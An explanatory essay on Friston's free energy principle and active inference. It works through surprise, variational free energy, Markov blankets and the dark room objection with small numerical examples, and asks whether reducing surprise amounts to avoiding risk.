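# Active inference and the free energy principle: does reducing surprise mean avoiding risk?

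## Surprise, free energy and the two ways to reduce them

The free energy principle is a mathematical account of how things that persist stay within their usual range of states. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed it in the mid-2000s as a theory of the brain, and he and others later extended it to living things in general and then to almost anything with a boundary. Its central claim is that anything that persists behaves as if it were reducing surprise, meaning how improbable its sensory input is under its own model of the world. Active inference is a family of agent models developed around the principle. An active inference agent perceives, learns and acts by lowering free energy, a quantity used in place of surprise because surprise is usually too hard to compute.

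Reducing surprise only partly overlaps with avoiding danger. Dangerous events are mostly rare in the life of a creature that has survived so far, and *An Investigation of the Free Energy Principle for Emotion Recognition* links the improbable encounters that a brain avoids with "existential risk". But many improbable events are harmless, and many dangerous ones are routine. "Risk" also has a technical meaning in active inference that differs from both its everyday meaning and its meaning in economics. Deciding whether agents that reduce surprise should avoid risk therefore requires some definitions, and a small example about rain will illustrate most of them.

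### Surprise under a model

A generative model is a joint probability distribution p(o, s) over observations o and the hidden states of the world s that cause them. A state is hidden when the agent must infer it from what it senses. The joint probability is the product of a prior p(s), the probability of each hidden state before any observation, and a likelihood p(o|s), the probability of each observation given that state.

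Suppose an agent is standing outdoors and its model gives rain a prior probability of 0.2. The agent gets wet with probability 0.9 if it rains and 0.1 if it doesn't (from sprinklers, puddles or passing cars). The total probability of getting wet is therefore 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

The surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, −ln p(o). Getting wet therefore has a surprise of 1.347 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), and staying dry has a surprise of 0.301 nats. A certain observation has zero surprise, and surprise grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. In *The free energy principle for action and perception*, Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017) say the word has caused much confusion, because the quantity is distinct from the feeling of surprise, and they prefer "surprisal". In their example, being out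 of water is very atypical for a fish, so it has high surprisal whatever the fish feels. Being on dry land has low surprisal for a cat, because surprisal depends on the model as well as the event.

Entropy is average surprise, with each observation weighted by its probability. For the agent outdoors, it is 0.26 × 1.347 + 0.74 × 0.301, or 0.573 nats. A system that senses the same few things nearly all the time has low entropy. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) use this to connect biology to surprise. They argue that an animal survives only within a limited range of states, so the entropy of its states must be low. If the animal visits those states in stable proportions, the entropy of what it senses equals its surprise averaged over a long time.

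### Why agents need a bound

To find the 0.26, the agent only had to sum over the two hidden states that could have made it wet. With forty hidden variables, each either true or false, there are more than a trillion combinations, and with continuous variables the sum becomes an integral that often has no usable solution. An agent in a complex world therefore cannot directly calculate how surprising its sensations are. *Perception and self-organized instability* describes the calculation as an "impossible averaging" over hidden states.

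The way round this uses a second distribution, q(s), which represents the agent's current belief about the hidden state. It can be any distribution at all, including a bad one, and "belief" here implies no conscious thought; in a brain, the activity and connection strengths of neurons would encode it. To measure how far one distribution departs from another, statisticians use the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

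D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) ln( q(x) / p(x) )

The divergence D(q ‖ p) is zero when q and p are the same and positive otherwise. It is a distance only in a loose sense, because D(q ‖ p) and D(p ‖ q) generally differ.

Variational free energy compares the belief with the joint probability in the generative model:

F = Σ q(s) ln( q(s) / p(o, s) )

The agent has everything this formula requires, namely its belief, its model and the present observation. Now rewrite p(o, s) as p(s|o) × p(o), where p(s|o) is the exact posterior, the belief that Bayes' rule would produce from the evidence. Because p(o) is the same for every hidden state, it comes out of the sum:

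F = D( q(s) ‖ p(s|o) ) − ln p(o)

Free energy is surprise plus the divergence of the agent's belief from the exact posterior. The divergence cannot be negative, so free energy is never smaller than surprise. An agent can lower free energy without knowing either the surprise or the divergence.

Suppose the agent has just got wet. The exact posterior probability of rain is 0.18 / 0.26, or 0.692. The table gives the free energy of four beliefs about rain, given that the agent is wet.

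| Belief that it is raining | Surprise of "wet" | Divergence from the posterior | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (the prior, unrevised) | 1.347 | 0.516 | 1.863 |
| 0.5 | 1.347 | 0.080 | 1.427 |
| 0.692 (the exact posterior) | 1.347 | 0 | 1.347 |
| 1.0 | 1.347 | 0.368 | 1.715 |

Ignoring the evidence and jumping to certainty both give higher free energy than the exact posterior does. Free energy also equals complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is the divergence of the belief from the prior, and accuracy is the average log-probability of the observation under the belief. For a 50/50 belief, complexity is 0.223 and accuracy is −1.204. For the exact posterior, they are 0.566 and −0.781, so the belief is further from the prior but fits the observation better. De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, describes this as a trade-off between predicting new data well and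 not forgetting what past data taught.

Free energy is not the only possible substitute for surprise, since adding any non-negative quantity to surprise also gives an upper bound on it. Free energy is useful because an agent can compute it, and because lowering it moves the agent's belief towards the one Bayes' rule would give. Lowering free energy does not necessarily lower surprise, which stays the same throughout the table. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) objects to the common claim that minimising free energy also minimises surprise, because in general only the bound comes down.

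### Changing the belief, changing the input

Perception is the revision of the belief q(s) in light of an observation. It lowers the agent's free energy from 1.863 to 1.347 but no further, because the model gave being wet a probability of 0.26, and revising the belief about the weather doesn't change that probability. Buckley and colleagues make the general point that updating beliefs tightens the bound on surprise but cannot reduce surprise directly.

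Learning changes the model itself. If the agent gets wet day after day, it may raise its prior for rain from 0.2 to 0.6. The probability of getting wet is then 0.58, and the surprise falls to 0.545. *Inference of Affordances and Active Motor Control in Simulated Agents* (2022) describes perception as the short-term adjustment of the internal model and learning as the long-term one.

The remaining option is to act by going indoors, where the agent stays dry. Under the original model, the surprise of what it senses then drops to 0.301. Active inference is named after this half of the theory, in which the agent makes the world fit the prediction.

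Action depends on perception more than this neat division suggests. Imagine an agent that goes indoors but keeps its belief about rain stuck at 50/50. Its free energy is 1.427 when it is wet and, because the example happens to be symmetrical, exactly 1.427 when it is dry. An agent steering by free energy would have no reason to go in. Only when the belief follows the evidence does the bound sit close enough to surprise for the difference between 1.347 and 0.301 to appear. (The indoor agent also ends up rather foolish. Its model contains no roof, so it credits the dryness to the weather and puts the chance of rain at 0.027.)

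A more serious problem is that the figure of 0.301 assumes the agent still judges its situation by the original prior of 0.2. If the agent instead carries its new belief forward and expects the rain to continue with probability 0.692, it expects to be wet with probability 0.654. Going indoors to be dry would then have a surprise of 1.061, compared with 0.425 for staying out in the rain, so the agent would reduce surprise by staying out.

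So the agent will go indoors only if its expectation of being dry persists despite the evidence. Buckley and colleagues accept this. They write that some expectations in an organism's model cannot be satisfied by perception, and that these effectively encode the organism's desires. For example, an organism whose model prescribes a certain local temperature will act to bring about that temperature when it senses a different one. They add that the approach assumes such expectations are good for the organism's survival, perhaps because evolution shaped them. This assumption, which does not follow from the algebra, is what would make low surprise coincide with safety.

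A simulation in the 2009 paper by Friston and colleagues shows how much an agent's expectations govern what it does. They built an agent whose model predicted that it would travel along a Lorenz attractor, a looping chaotic path that never quite repeats. The simulated environment did not produce this motion, and without action or outside forces the agent's states would have decayed to zero. The researchers made the predictions extremely precise, with a standard deviation of about 0.0003, so that the agent resolved each mismatch by moving instead of revising its expectations. It traced the path and kept to it when an outside force pushed it. When they switched action off, the forces only moved the agent around its resting point. The agent received no reward for following the path, and it would have followed a ruinous path just as closely if its model had predicted one.

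Critics raise a related worry, known as the "dark room" problem, that an agent seeking low surprise should shut itself away somewhere monotonous. Later versions of active inference partly address this by having the agent minimise expected free energy, rather than free energy, when it plans. Expected free energy is lower for plans that are expected to bring the agent closer to its preferred outcomes or give it more information.

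### The principle and the agent models

Writers often conflate the free energy principle with active inference, which confuses the question about risk. The principle is a claim about all systems that persist. Ramstead (2024), in *The Free Energy Principle*, applies it to rocks, trees and societies, provided that each has the right kind of statistical boundary (a Markov blanket). He writes only that such things look to an outside observer as if they minimise surprise or its upper bound. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) compares the free energy principle to that of least action in physics, which gives no instructions for throwing a ball. The paper treats the free energy principle as a general description of things defined in a particular way. Getting a falsifiable theory from it requires committing to a specific generative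 model.

People make that commitment in active inference. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2024) presents it as a theory of how an agent learns and selects actions. In their formulation, the agent has a generative model of how its actions change hidden states and how hidden states produce observations, and a separate preference distribution over observations. At every step, the agent updates its belief, scores each available sequence of future actions by expected free energy, draws one sequence at random, with lower-scoring sequences more likely to be drawn, and performs the first action in it.

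A rock carries out no such procedure, and it would be odd to ask whether a rock should avoid risk. The principle might hold for every bacterium without any bacterium computing a free energy, and a robot that runs an active inference program may work well or badly whatever is true of rocks. De Vries connects the two by saying that systems that maintain themselves can, "under suitable assumptions", be described as if they minimise free energy, and that active inference puts this description to practical use. Asking whether reducing surprise is a sound motive only makes sense for agents that have motives, so it is mainly a question about active inference.

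The overlap has historical causes. In the nineteenth century the physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that the brain must infer the causes of its sensations unconsciously. *Predictions not commands* recounts that he was struck by how retinal signals, which he thought could differ only in hue, intensity and position, give rise to a world with depth and objects of constant size. Helmholtz also devised the free energy of thermodynamics, but he never connected it with perception. *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* credits that step to Peter Dayan, Geoffrey Hinton, Radford Neal and Richard Zemel, who named their neural network for perception the Helmholtz machine. It drew on variational Bayes, a set of methods with roots in physics that replace an intractable probability calculation with a search for the best approximate belief. Friston applied these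 methods to the cortex in a 2005 paper and later extended them to action and the survival of organisms. Free energy in his sense is a measure of information, not of physical energy.

### Three meanings of "risk"

In decision theory, risk aversion means preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payout. Someone who takes £50 over a coin toss for £100 or nothing is risk-averse, even though neither option is dangerous.

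In everyday use, risk means hazard, a chance of injury, loss or destruction. Hazard and surprise can each occur without the other. A trawlerman expects winter storms, though one of them may kill him. A stranger handing him a sandwich on the quay is far less probable but does him no harm.

Risk in active inference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the outcomes an agent predicts from a plan and the outcomes it prefers. Van Oostrum and colleagues define it over observations; other versions use hidden states. Suppose the agent's preference distribution gives 0.95 to being dry and 0.05 to being wet. If it stays outdoors under the original model, it predicts 0.74 and 0.26, and the risk is 0.244 nats. If it goes indoors, it is certain of staying dry, but the risk is still 0.051 nats because its preference distribution gives being dry a probability of 0.95 rather than 1.

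## The case that whatever persists must reduce surprise

Low surprise coincides with safety only if an agent expects the conditions it needs to survive. Friston argues that survival itself guarantees this. A living animal has spent its life in conditions that animals of its kind can survive, so those conditions are probable for it. The improbable ones include those that would have killed it. Friston, speaking as a physicist, stated the principle as "avoid surprises and you will last longer" in a 2012 paper written as a conversation with Thornton, an information theorist, and Clark, a philosopher.

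### From body temperature to average surprise

A living person's temperature stays within narrow bounds. Friston and Ao (2011), in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, say that an organism that crosses such bounds becomes something else, usually by dying. They define an agent by the probability of each of its states, and argue that these probabilities must stay steady for it to remain the same agent. The paper *Schrödinger’s What is Life?* retells one of Friston's earlier illustrations, in which an imaginary snowflake with wings must stay in air cold enough to keep it from melting.

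If the probabilities hold steady, the probability of a state is the share of time the organism spends in it. Suppose someone takes a person's temperature every hour for 1,000 hours, rounds to the nearest degree, and gets 37°C 680 times, 36°C 160 times and 38°C 160 times. A reading of 37°C then has a surprise of −ln 0.68, or 0.386 nats, and a reading of 36°C or 38°C has a surprise of 1.833 nats. The average surprise, which is the entropy of the readings, is 0.849 nats. A body that spent equal time at each of the twenty whole-degree temperatures from 21°C to 40°C would average 2.996 nats.

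Friston and Ao warn that surprise depends on the kind of agent. The readings above roughly fit a bell curve centred on 37°C with a standard deviation of 0.5°C. A body in a mortuary refrigerator at a constant 4°C produces readings with zero entropy, but under the living person's curve each one is over 2,000 nats more surprising than a reading of 37°C. The argument therefore requires low surprise under a model of the organism itself, not merely constant readings.

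The organism also has no direct access to most of the states that matter to it, only to signals from its receptors, so Friston and Ao apply the requirement to sensations instead of states. The organism cannot calculate the surprise of its sensations either, but it can lower their free energy. Replacing states with sensations works only as well as the receptors do. People cannot smell carbon monoxide, so a room filling with it may produce no surprising sensations until it is too late.

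So far the organism might keep its average surprise low by luck. Random disturbance rules this out. Physicists often describe a changing system by an equation of the form

dx/dt = f(x) + ω

where the flow f(x) is the part of the motion that depends on the present state and ω is noise. Suppose noise alone adds a variance of 0.1 (in squared degrees) to body temperature every hour. A body that started at 37°C and never corrected itself would typically be about 3.2°C out after 100 hours, and the error would keep growing. For the bell curve to stay where it is, the flow has to cancel this spreading exactly. With a single variable, it must be

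f(x) = −Γ × (slope of surprise at x)

where Γ is half the variance that noise adds per hour, here 0.05. At 38°C surprise rises by 4 nats per degree, so the body must be cooling at 0.2°C an hour. At 39°C it must cool twice as fast. Any noisy system of this kind that holds a steady distribution moves, on average, down the slope of its own surprise.

This is the mathematical core of the case, and it changes what the principle claims. The older argument was that systems that fail to minimise free energy cannot exist, because the entropy of their sensory states would grow indefinitely, and that living things must therefore minimise it. Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, conceded that this was somewhat tautological and turned it round: any system that exists will appear to minimise free energy. (Critics reply that the new version is tautological too.)

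### Markov blankets

The claim that an organism keeps to its usual states requires a way to separate its states from those of everything else. The free energy principle does this with a Markov blanket, a term the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988 for Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables it directly influences. A variable's Markov blanket consists of its parents (the variables that point to it), its children (the variables it points to) and its children's other parents, or co-parents.

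The temperature of a room with an electric heater on a timer has two parents, the outdoor temperature and the heater's output. Its child is the reading on a battery-powered thermometer. The battery's charge is a co-parent, because a weak battery also lowers the reading. Someone who knows these four things learns nothing more about the room's temperature from the month, the timer setting or the electricity bill. The battery's charge belongs in the blanket because a low reading is much weaker evidence of a cold room when the battery is nearly flat.

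Friston applied the idea to systems that change over time, and divided the blanket into sensory states, which carry influence inwards, and active states, which carry it outwards. The table lists the four kinds of state, with a cell and a thermostat as examples.

| States | In a cell | In a thermostat | No direct influence from |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | Surrounding medium | Air in the room | Internal states |
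| Sensory | Surface of the membrane | Temperature of the probe | Internal states |
| Internal | Chemistry inside the cell | Voltage in the circuit | External states |
| Active | Protein filaments under the membrane | Output of the heater | External states |

The influences form a loop. The room warms the probe, the probe changes the voltage, the voltage controls the heater, and the heater warms the room.

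In the 2013 paper, Friston argued that blankets are almost inevitable wherever forces act only over short distances. Things that are far apart can then affect each other only through whatever lies between them, which forms a blanket. But the blanket has to last. In his view, the surface of a cell qualifies but a candle flame does not, because the flow of gas destroys any pattern of molecules in the flame almost at once. Researchers disagree about whether blankets pick out real agents or only the boundaries that a modeller chose to draw.

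### How an inside can encode an outside

The argument's boldest claim is that if a system has a blanket and a steady state, its inside will look as if it holds beliefs about the outside. Da Costa, Friston and colleagues derive this in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (2021) for systems whose states follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

Suppose an engineer logs data from a room with a thermostat for a year, keeps only the entries in which the heater was at half power, and sorts them by probe temperature.

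| Probe | Average voltage in the circuit | Average temperature of the room |
|---|---|---|
| 18°C | 1.8 V | 18.4°C |
| 20°C | 2.0 V | 20.0°C |
| 22°C | 2.2 V | 21.6°C |

The room is closer to 20°C than the probe is because extreme probe temperatures are partly error. For any given probe temperature, the voltage provides no further information about the room, which is what it means for the probe and heater to form a blanket. Over the whole log, however, voltage and room temperature rise and fall together because both vary with the probe temperature. The engineer can therefore leave out the probe and pair each average voltage with an average room temperature, such as 1.8 V with 18.4°C. Da Costa and colleagues call this pairing a synchronisation map.

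They then attach a full probability distribution to each internal state. For the thermostat, this is a bell curve centred on the room temperature that corresponds to the voltage. Its width matches the actual spread of room temperatures at a given probe temperature, assumed here to be a standard deviation of 0.5°C. When the probe is at 18°C and the voltage is 1.8 V, the curve is exactly the posterior given by Bayes' rule. If the voltage were 1.9 V, the curve would be centred on 19.2°C and its divergence from the posterior would be 1.28 nats. The average voltage at each probe temperature therefore has the lowest divergence. It is also the most probable voltage, so it has the lowest free energy, which in this derivation is the divergence plus the joint surprise of the blanket and internal states.

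The map exists only if any two blanket states with the same average internal state also have the same average external state. A circuit that gave 1.5 V for every probe temperature below 15°C would break this rule, because 1.5 V could correspond to a cool room or a freezing one. Da Costa and colleagues show that if the internal states have at least as many dimensions as the blanket, a coupling chosen at random will meet the condition with probability 1. Friston and colleagues, in their simplified account of the principle, set a stricter requirement that the internal states and the active states each outnumber the sensory states. They conclude that the principle applies to "large particles with a nontrivial internal dynamics", which would leave out a thermostat with one state of each kind.

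For each sensory state, the average active state also minimises free energy. When Da Costa and colleagues simulated a system after a surprising sensory state, its active states rose to compensate, and the system settled back to its usual values in shrinking oscillations, much as a room's temperature does under a simple controller. They interpret the steady state as the agent's preferences or goal. This interpretation is generous, because a faulty thermostat that reliably holds a nursery at 35°C also has a steady state, and 35°C would count as its goal. Whether we can infer what a system should do from what it usually does is a separate problem.

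In the rain example, perception lowered the divergence and left surprise unchanged. Friston and colleagues instead define the belief as equal to the posterior, so the divergence is always zero and only surprise can change. They ask whether calling this inference is "just teleological window-dressing", and answer that the most likely paths of such a system are also those of a Bayesian filter, an algorithm that engineers use to track hidden quantities from noisy measurements. The mathematical correspondence is real, but it allows a loose sense of "belief". Friston and colleagues accept that one could swap the labels and describe the outside as tracking the inside, so that the room would hold beliefs about the thermostat. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, add that nobody outside a blanket can observe the internal states, so one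 can only say it "looks as if" they infer anything.

### The good regulator theorem

The idea that a thing must reflect its surroundings to control them is older than the free energy principle. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who worked in cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), published the good regulator theorem, which Thornton and colleagues quote as "every Good Regulator of a system must be a model of that system".

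Friston reaches a similar conclusion by another route. In Bayesian statistics, the probability a model assigns to the data is the evidence for that model, so lowering surprise is the same as raising the evidence. An organism that keeps its surprise low over a lifetime is therefore a model well supported by its own sensations. *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* (2021) calls this self-evidencing. In 2013 Friston described his result as "exactly consistent" with Conant and Ashby's, and in *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* (2019) he listed their theorem among the ideas he hoped to ground in physics.

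Conant and Ashby start with something that regulates well, whereas Friston starts with something that merely persists behind a boundary. Their theorem gives his argument some support, but only for things that persist because they regulate.

It also allows a very minimal notion of a model. The thermostat's voltage models the room in the sense that it varies with the room's temperature. Nothing in the circuit corresponds to an open window, so the thermostat cannot act until the air has cooled. An organism's model is richer and, on this view, extends beyond its brain. Andy Clark, the philosopher in the 2012 conversation, includes the body's form, its mechanics and the initial wiring of the nervous system, all of which learning then adjusts.

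### From averages over time to whole paths

From 2006 to 2013, Friston based the argument on averages over time. *Life as we know it* assumes that living systems are ergodic, meaning that the average of any measurement of them settles down given enough time. Under this assumption, the share of hours spent at 37°C could stand in for a probability. The assumption is a strong one for an animal that grows, ages and lives only once.

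In his 2019 monograph, Friston instead based the argument on a steady-state density, a probability distribution over the system's states that stays the same for the period of interest. It is a nonequilibrium steady state because an organism maintains it by exchanging energy and matter with its surroundings, and a cell at thermodynamic equilibrium is dead. Friston still assumed that the system was "weakly mixing", a condition that makes long-run averages settle, so in this respect the change was smaller than it looks. Da Costa and colleagues dropped this condition two years later. They required the distribution to be Gaussian and the same at every moment, but the system could be non-ergodic or even free of noise.

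A Markov blanket in a steady-state density is a statistical boundary and need not be a physical one. Da Costa and colleagues give an example with three variables in which the internal and external states directly influence each other but are still independent once the blanket state is known.

*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* drops the remaining assumption, that a steady state exists, and assigns probabilities to whole paths through the space of states. It still requires that the flow stay the same over the period of interest and that the inside and outside not influence each other directly. The surprise of a path then reflects how far noise has pushed the system off the course it would otherwise have taken. In *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, Da Costa (2023) now regards a blanket over paths as the proper way to define a boundary. He also reports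 a conjecture, so far only partially proved, that in sufficiently complex systems a blanket over paths implies one over states.

The path version has limitations too. It relies on a mapping from blanket paths to internal paths that has been conjectured but not proved in general. Its result for action covers only systems large enough for their noise to average out. The path version also weakens the link between low surprise and persistence, because a path can end, whereas a steady state by definition continues. For example, a Pacific salmon that swims upriver, spawns and dies has taken the most probable path for its species.

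### Average surprise and momentary surprise

In all the versions that start from a steady state, persistence limits only the long-run average of surprise, so single moments can be very surprising. For example, a hungry fox could stay in its den or cross a busy road to find food. Staying has a surprise of 0.5 nats in the first hour, rising by 0.5 nats every hour as the fox grows hungrier. Crossing takes an hour and has a surprise of 5 nats, after which surprise returns to 0.5 nats an hour. Over ten hours, surprise averages 2.75 nats an hour if the fox stays and 0.95 if it crosses at the start. But a fox that minimised surprise one hour at a time would have no reason to cross, because even in the tenth hour staying is no more surprising than crossing.

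Some accounts blur the difference between average surprise and surprise at a given moment. *Generalised free energy and active inference* (2019) notes that in a steady state the average over time equals the average over all the states a system might be in, and concludes that living things must minimise their surprise "at any given time". But the equality of two averages doesn't establish anything about a particular moment.

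Free energy can also rise temporarily in systems that do no planning. With one variable, the flow can hold a distribution steady only by moving directly toward lower surprise. With several, the system can also circulate along lines of equal surprise as its surprise falls, and Friston compares this motion to walking up a winding mountain path whose summit is the most probable state. Da Costa and colleagues started simulated systems in improbable states and averaged many runs. Free energy fell steadily in one simulation but not in another, which included action, because circulation at first carried the system away from the best action. They note that circulation still speeds up the return to the steady state.

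The averaging also runs over several timescales. Thornton, the information theorist in the 2012 conversation, imagines going to a football match and finding the players running round the edge of the pitch. He can reduce his surprise by deciding that it is an athletics meeting. But he objects that this helps only if he already has a suitable interpretation to switch to, and that reducing surprise cannot explain where the interpretation came from without going in a circle. Friston answers that he acquired the idea of athletics by reducing free energy through learning, and survived long enough to learn because evolution had reduced it over generations. On this account a child who explores an unfamiliar house has a more surprising afternoon in return for a better model later on. Clark accepts that people often find themselves in surprising situations, "though not too often on pain of death".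 (Daredevils, who go looking for such situations, are a harder case.)

The argument comes closest to a recommendation to avoid hazards when it is applied to death, but it then depends on assuming survival. *The hierarchically mechanistic mind* (2019) counts harmful changes of state as surprising "given that the creature in question continues to survive". This condition is needed because death is otherwise one of the most predictable events in any life. Even then, the argument applies best to dangers that quickly push an animal out of its usual states, such as extreme cold or a lack of air. A danger that kills slowly can leave the animal in familiar states for decades. A heavy smoker's daily cigarettes, for example, are highly predictable.

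## The case that reducing surprise cannot motivate an agent

Critics of the free energy principle argue that an agent that aimed only to reduce surprise would find the least changing place it could reach and stay there. Their usual example is a dark, silent room, where nothing happens and the agent can predict each moment from the one before until it dies of thirst. The critics conclude that something other than reducing surprise must motivate animals, which rarely live like this.

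If an agent cares only about reducing surprise, predictable hunger gives it no reason to leave a dark room. Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), quote the philosopher Colin Klein's answer to the objection that hunger would drive the agent out. Klein argues that hunger is easy to predict: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

### Thornton's dilemma

In the 2012 conversation with Friston and Clark, Thornton argued that the idea that agents reduce surprise is either absurd or empty. Surprise depends on probabilities, which depend on how the agent interprets its sensations. If the agent doesn't interpret them at all, and takes the probability of each signal to be how often that signal has arrived, it can best reduce surprise by blocking its senses or moving to the dullest place available. Thornton says in the conversation that such agents "behave very stupidly indeed".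 If the agent may instead interpret its sensations in any way, then for anything it does, there is some model under which doing it reduces surprise, so the idea is true by definition.

Thornton imagines four robots that are supposed to film a football match. All of them minimise surprise, but each calculates probabilities differently. A blob of pink pixels appears in the corner of every robot's picture. The first robot expects the colours of solid objects in a stadium, finds pink rather unlikely, and crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. The second takes its probabilities from the picture itself, finds the blob entirely normal, and does nothing. The third expects texture everywhere, so it wanders off and ends up looking at a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth uses knowledge of football to calculate probabilities, recognises the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch,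 and flees.

Clark objected that the choice of model isn't really free, because robots that film badly would not survive for long. Friston agreed, and said that only one model would have the lowest average free energy in a given environment. Clark then asked what determines the job the robots should be judged on and the period the average should cover. Friston answered that the job is to minimise free energy over time, "nothing more, and nothing less". Nobody would buy footage from the robot whose picture is entirely normal under its model, but by Friston's standard that robot looks like the best of the four.

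Clark also pointed out that many kinds of animal live in the same wood, and he doubted that one of them could be the optimal inhabitant. Friston thought it possible in principle to rank them by the entropy of their sensory states. A tick, which can wait on a grass stem for weeks, would presumably have much lower entropy than a fox and so rank higher.

### Surprise relative to a model

Friston's main reply is that the dark room problem confuses the entropy of the sensory signals, H(s), with their average surprise under the agent's model m, H(s|m). (Here s stands for signals, not hidden states.) A dark room minimises H(s), but the free energy principle concerns H(s|m). An agent whose model predicts a stimulating environment will find the dark room surprising and leave.

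Supporters generally regard this as decisive. Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, call the dark room problem "merely a misapprehension" about the meaning of surprise. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has since restated the objection, concluding that "There's more to life than that". *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* replies, as Friston did to Thornton, that uncertainty is always relative to a model and that models differ between species and individuals.

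Suppose a woman's model treats each waking hour separately and assigns a probability of 0.6 to company, 0.35 to quiet daylight and 0.05 to a dark cellar. Her average surprise is the entropy of how she actually divides her hours among the three, plus the divergence of that division from her model.

| How she spends her hours | Entropy of the signals | Divergence from her model | Average surprise |
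|---|---|---|---|
| Always in the cellar | 0 | 2.996 | 2.996 |
| In the proportions her model predicts | 0.824 | 0 | 0.824 |
| Always in company | 0 | 0.511 | 0.511 |

Friston is right that she should leave the cellar. But her average surprise is lowest if she never leaves the party, even though her own model predicts that she will divide her time. Defining surprise relative to a model only changes the room she stays in from a dark one to a brightly lit one.

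Friston would answer that an animal's model must predict wandering from state to state, because evolution selected it in a changing world. Suppose that after four hours of company the woman's model assigns a probability of 0.2 to a fifth hour and 0.7 to quiet daylight. Another hour at the party then has a surprise of 1.609 nats and going home has 0.357, so she goes home. The model now includes her restlessness as well as her taste for company and her dislike of cellars.

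So the reply saves the principle from an absurd prediction, but only by attributing every difference between the woman and a cave beetle to the contents of their models, since both of them reduce surprise. Friston accepts this, and points out that some animals have evolved to live in caves. He also accepts that the argument looks circular, remarking that "Dark-Room agents can only exist if they can exist" and that the tautology is deliberate. He compares it to natural selection, where animals survive because they are fit and count as fit because they survive. The comparison is reasonable for a general description of life, but it is less help in explaining why a particular animal left the dark room, and Clark complained that the account was "a little bit too accommodating".

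Little and Sommer, in a 2013 commentary on Clark's work, found the appeal to evolved expectations unsatisfying and proposed that agents maximise mutual information instead of minimising entropy. Mutual information is the entropy of the signals minus the uncertainty about them that remains once the agent has made its predictions. It is zero in a dark room, where both terms are zero, and also in front of a television tuned to static, where both are large and cancel out. If a listener could hear any of four equally likely phrases of music, but knows the piece well enough to tell which comes next, the mutual information is ln 4, or 1.386 nats. This gives an agent a reason to leave the dark room, but it is a new aim, a preference for rich signals that the agent can predict, and it would give a starving agent no reason to eat if the agent could listen to familiar music instead.

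### Where the expectations come from

If the model explains the agent's behavior, its expectations must come from somewhere. Past experience is the obvious source, but an agent that acted to match it would make bad choices. Sims (2017), in *The Problems with Prediction*, quotes examples from the neuroscientists Gershman and Daw. They ask whether a wolf that finds an unusually large number of deer should eat only its usual amount, and whether someone who has always been poor should refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be such a rare state for her.

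Sims separates three complaints that are all called the dark room problem. Critics ask why an agent wouldn't avoid all stimulation, how reducing surprise could produce play and exploration, and whether a theory that answers both questions still has any content. A theorist could answer the first two by adding a separate reward-seeking mechanism. Sims thinks few supporters will want this, because much of the theory's appeal is that it explains perception and action by one principle. He also argues that in some apparent compromises, reducing surprise still governs behavior. In Clark's version, for example, a higher-level model determines when simple reward-seeking habits take over.

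The alternative is to say that some expectations are more basic than others. The lottery winner has learnt to expect poverty, but she also has an older, more basic expectation that she will acquire resources and keep herself fed, and this outweighs what she has learnt. Sims remarks that the more basic such expectations are, the more they look like expectations of states with high utility instead of high probability, which is close to what the critics have been saying.

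It is also hard to explain why deep expectations don't change. An animal's belief that it will be fed, if held in the brain, should weaken during a famine, like any other belief that meets contrary evidence. Fixing the expectation in the body, for instance in the animal's metabolism, would protect it, but would require an explanation of how a metabolism takes part in the brain's inferences. Sims's solution is to apply the free energy principle to the body as well. His example is a bacterium that photosynthesises by day and fixes nitrogen by night, two processes that are chemically incompatible. Its internal clock runs on a roughly 24-hour cycle even without light, which Sims treats as a prior expectation. If the bacterium is photosynthesising when the clock predicts darkness, the high level of phosphate acts as an error signal and resets the clock.

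The example shows that an expectation need not be a thought. But the word "expectation" then implies little, because a biologist can describe the clock fully without it. Sims himself considers the worry about triviality significant, and suggests that the principle may be an idealisation, like a frictionless plane, that is useful though not literally true.

Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, studied the paradox with a simulated agent and attributed it mainly to the assumption that agents should have accurate models of the world. They write about predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain works by reducing the mismatch between its predictions and its input. Under simplifying assumptions, this is equivalent to minimising free energy. In their commentary *Generative models as parsimonious descriptions of sensorimotor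 loops* (2019), they argue that a generative model can be a crude summary of how actions lead to sensations, and that it describes "valuable information and desires for an agent". An agent seeks food if its model predicts rewarding states and it acts to make those predictions true.

This answer openly puts desires into the model. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) describes it as standard in active inference to use priors on desired outcomes instead of a reward function. But this weakens one of the arguments for the free energy principle. Friston holds that an organism with low surprise is a well-supported model of its surroundings. If the model is biased towards what the organism wants, low surprise may show only that the organism has got what it wants.

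### Optimism and self-prediction

Sun and Firestone revived the dispute in 2020 in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They granted Friston's point that an agent that predicts it will not linger in dark rooms can reduce its prediction error by leaving. But they objected that such explanations are too easy to produce, and compared them with the psychologist B. F. Skinner's account of behaviour. Skinner held that reward explains behaviour, and when people did things that nobody rewarded, such as talking to themselves, he said that they were rewarding themselves. The linguist Noam Chomsky replied that this was either false or true of anything a person might do. Sun and Firestone think that predictions about oneself have the same weakness. One can say that people dance because they predict they won't stay still, but one can explain any other activity in the same way.

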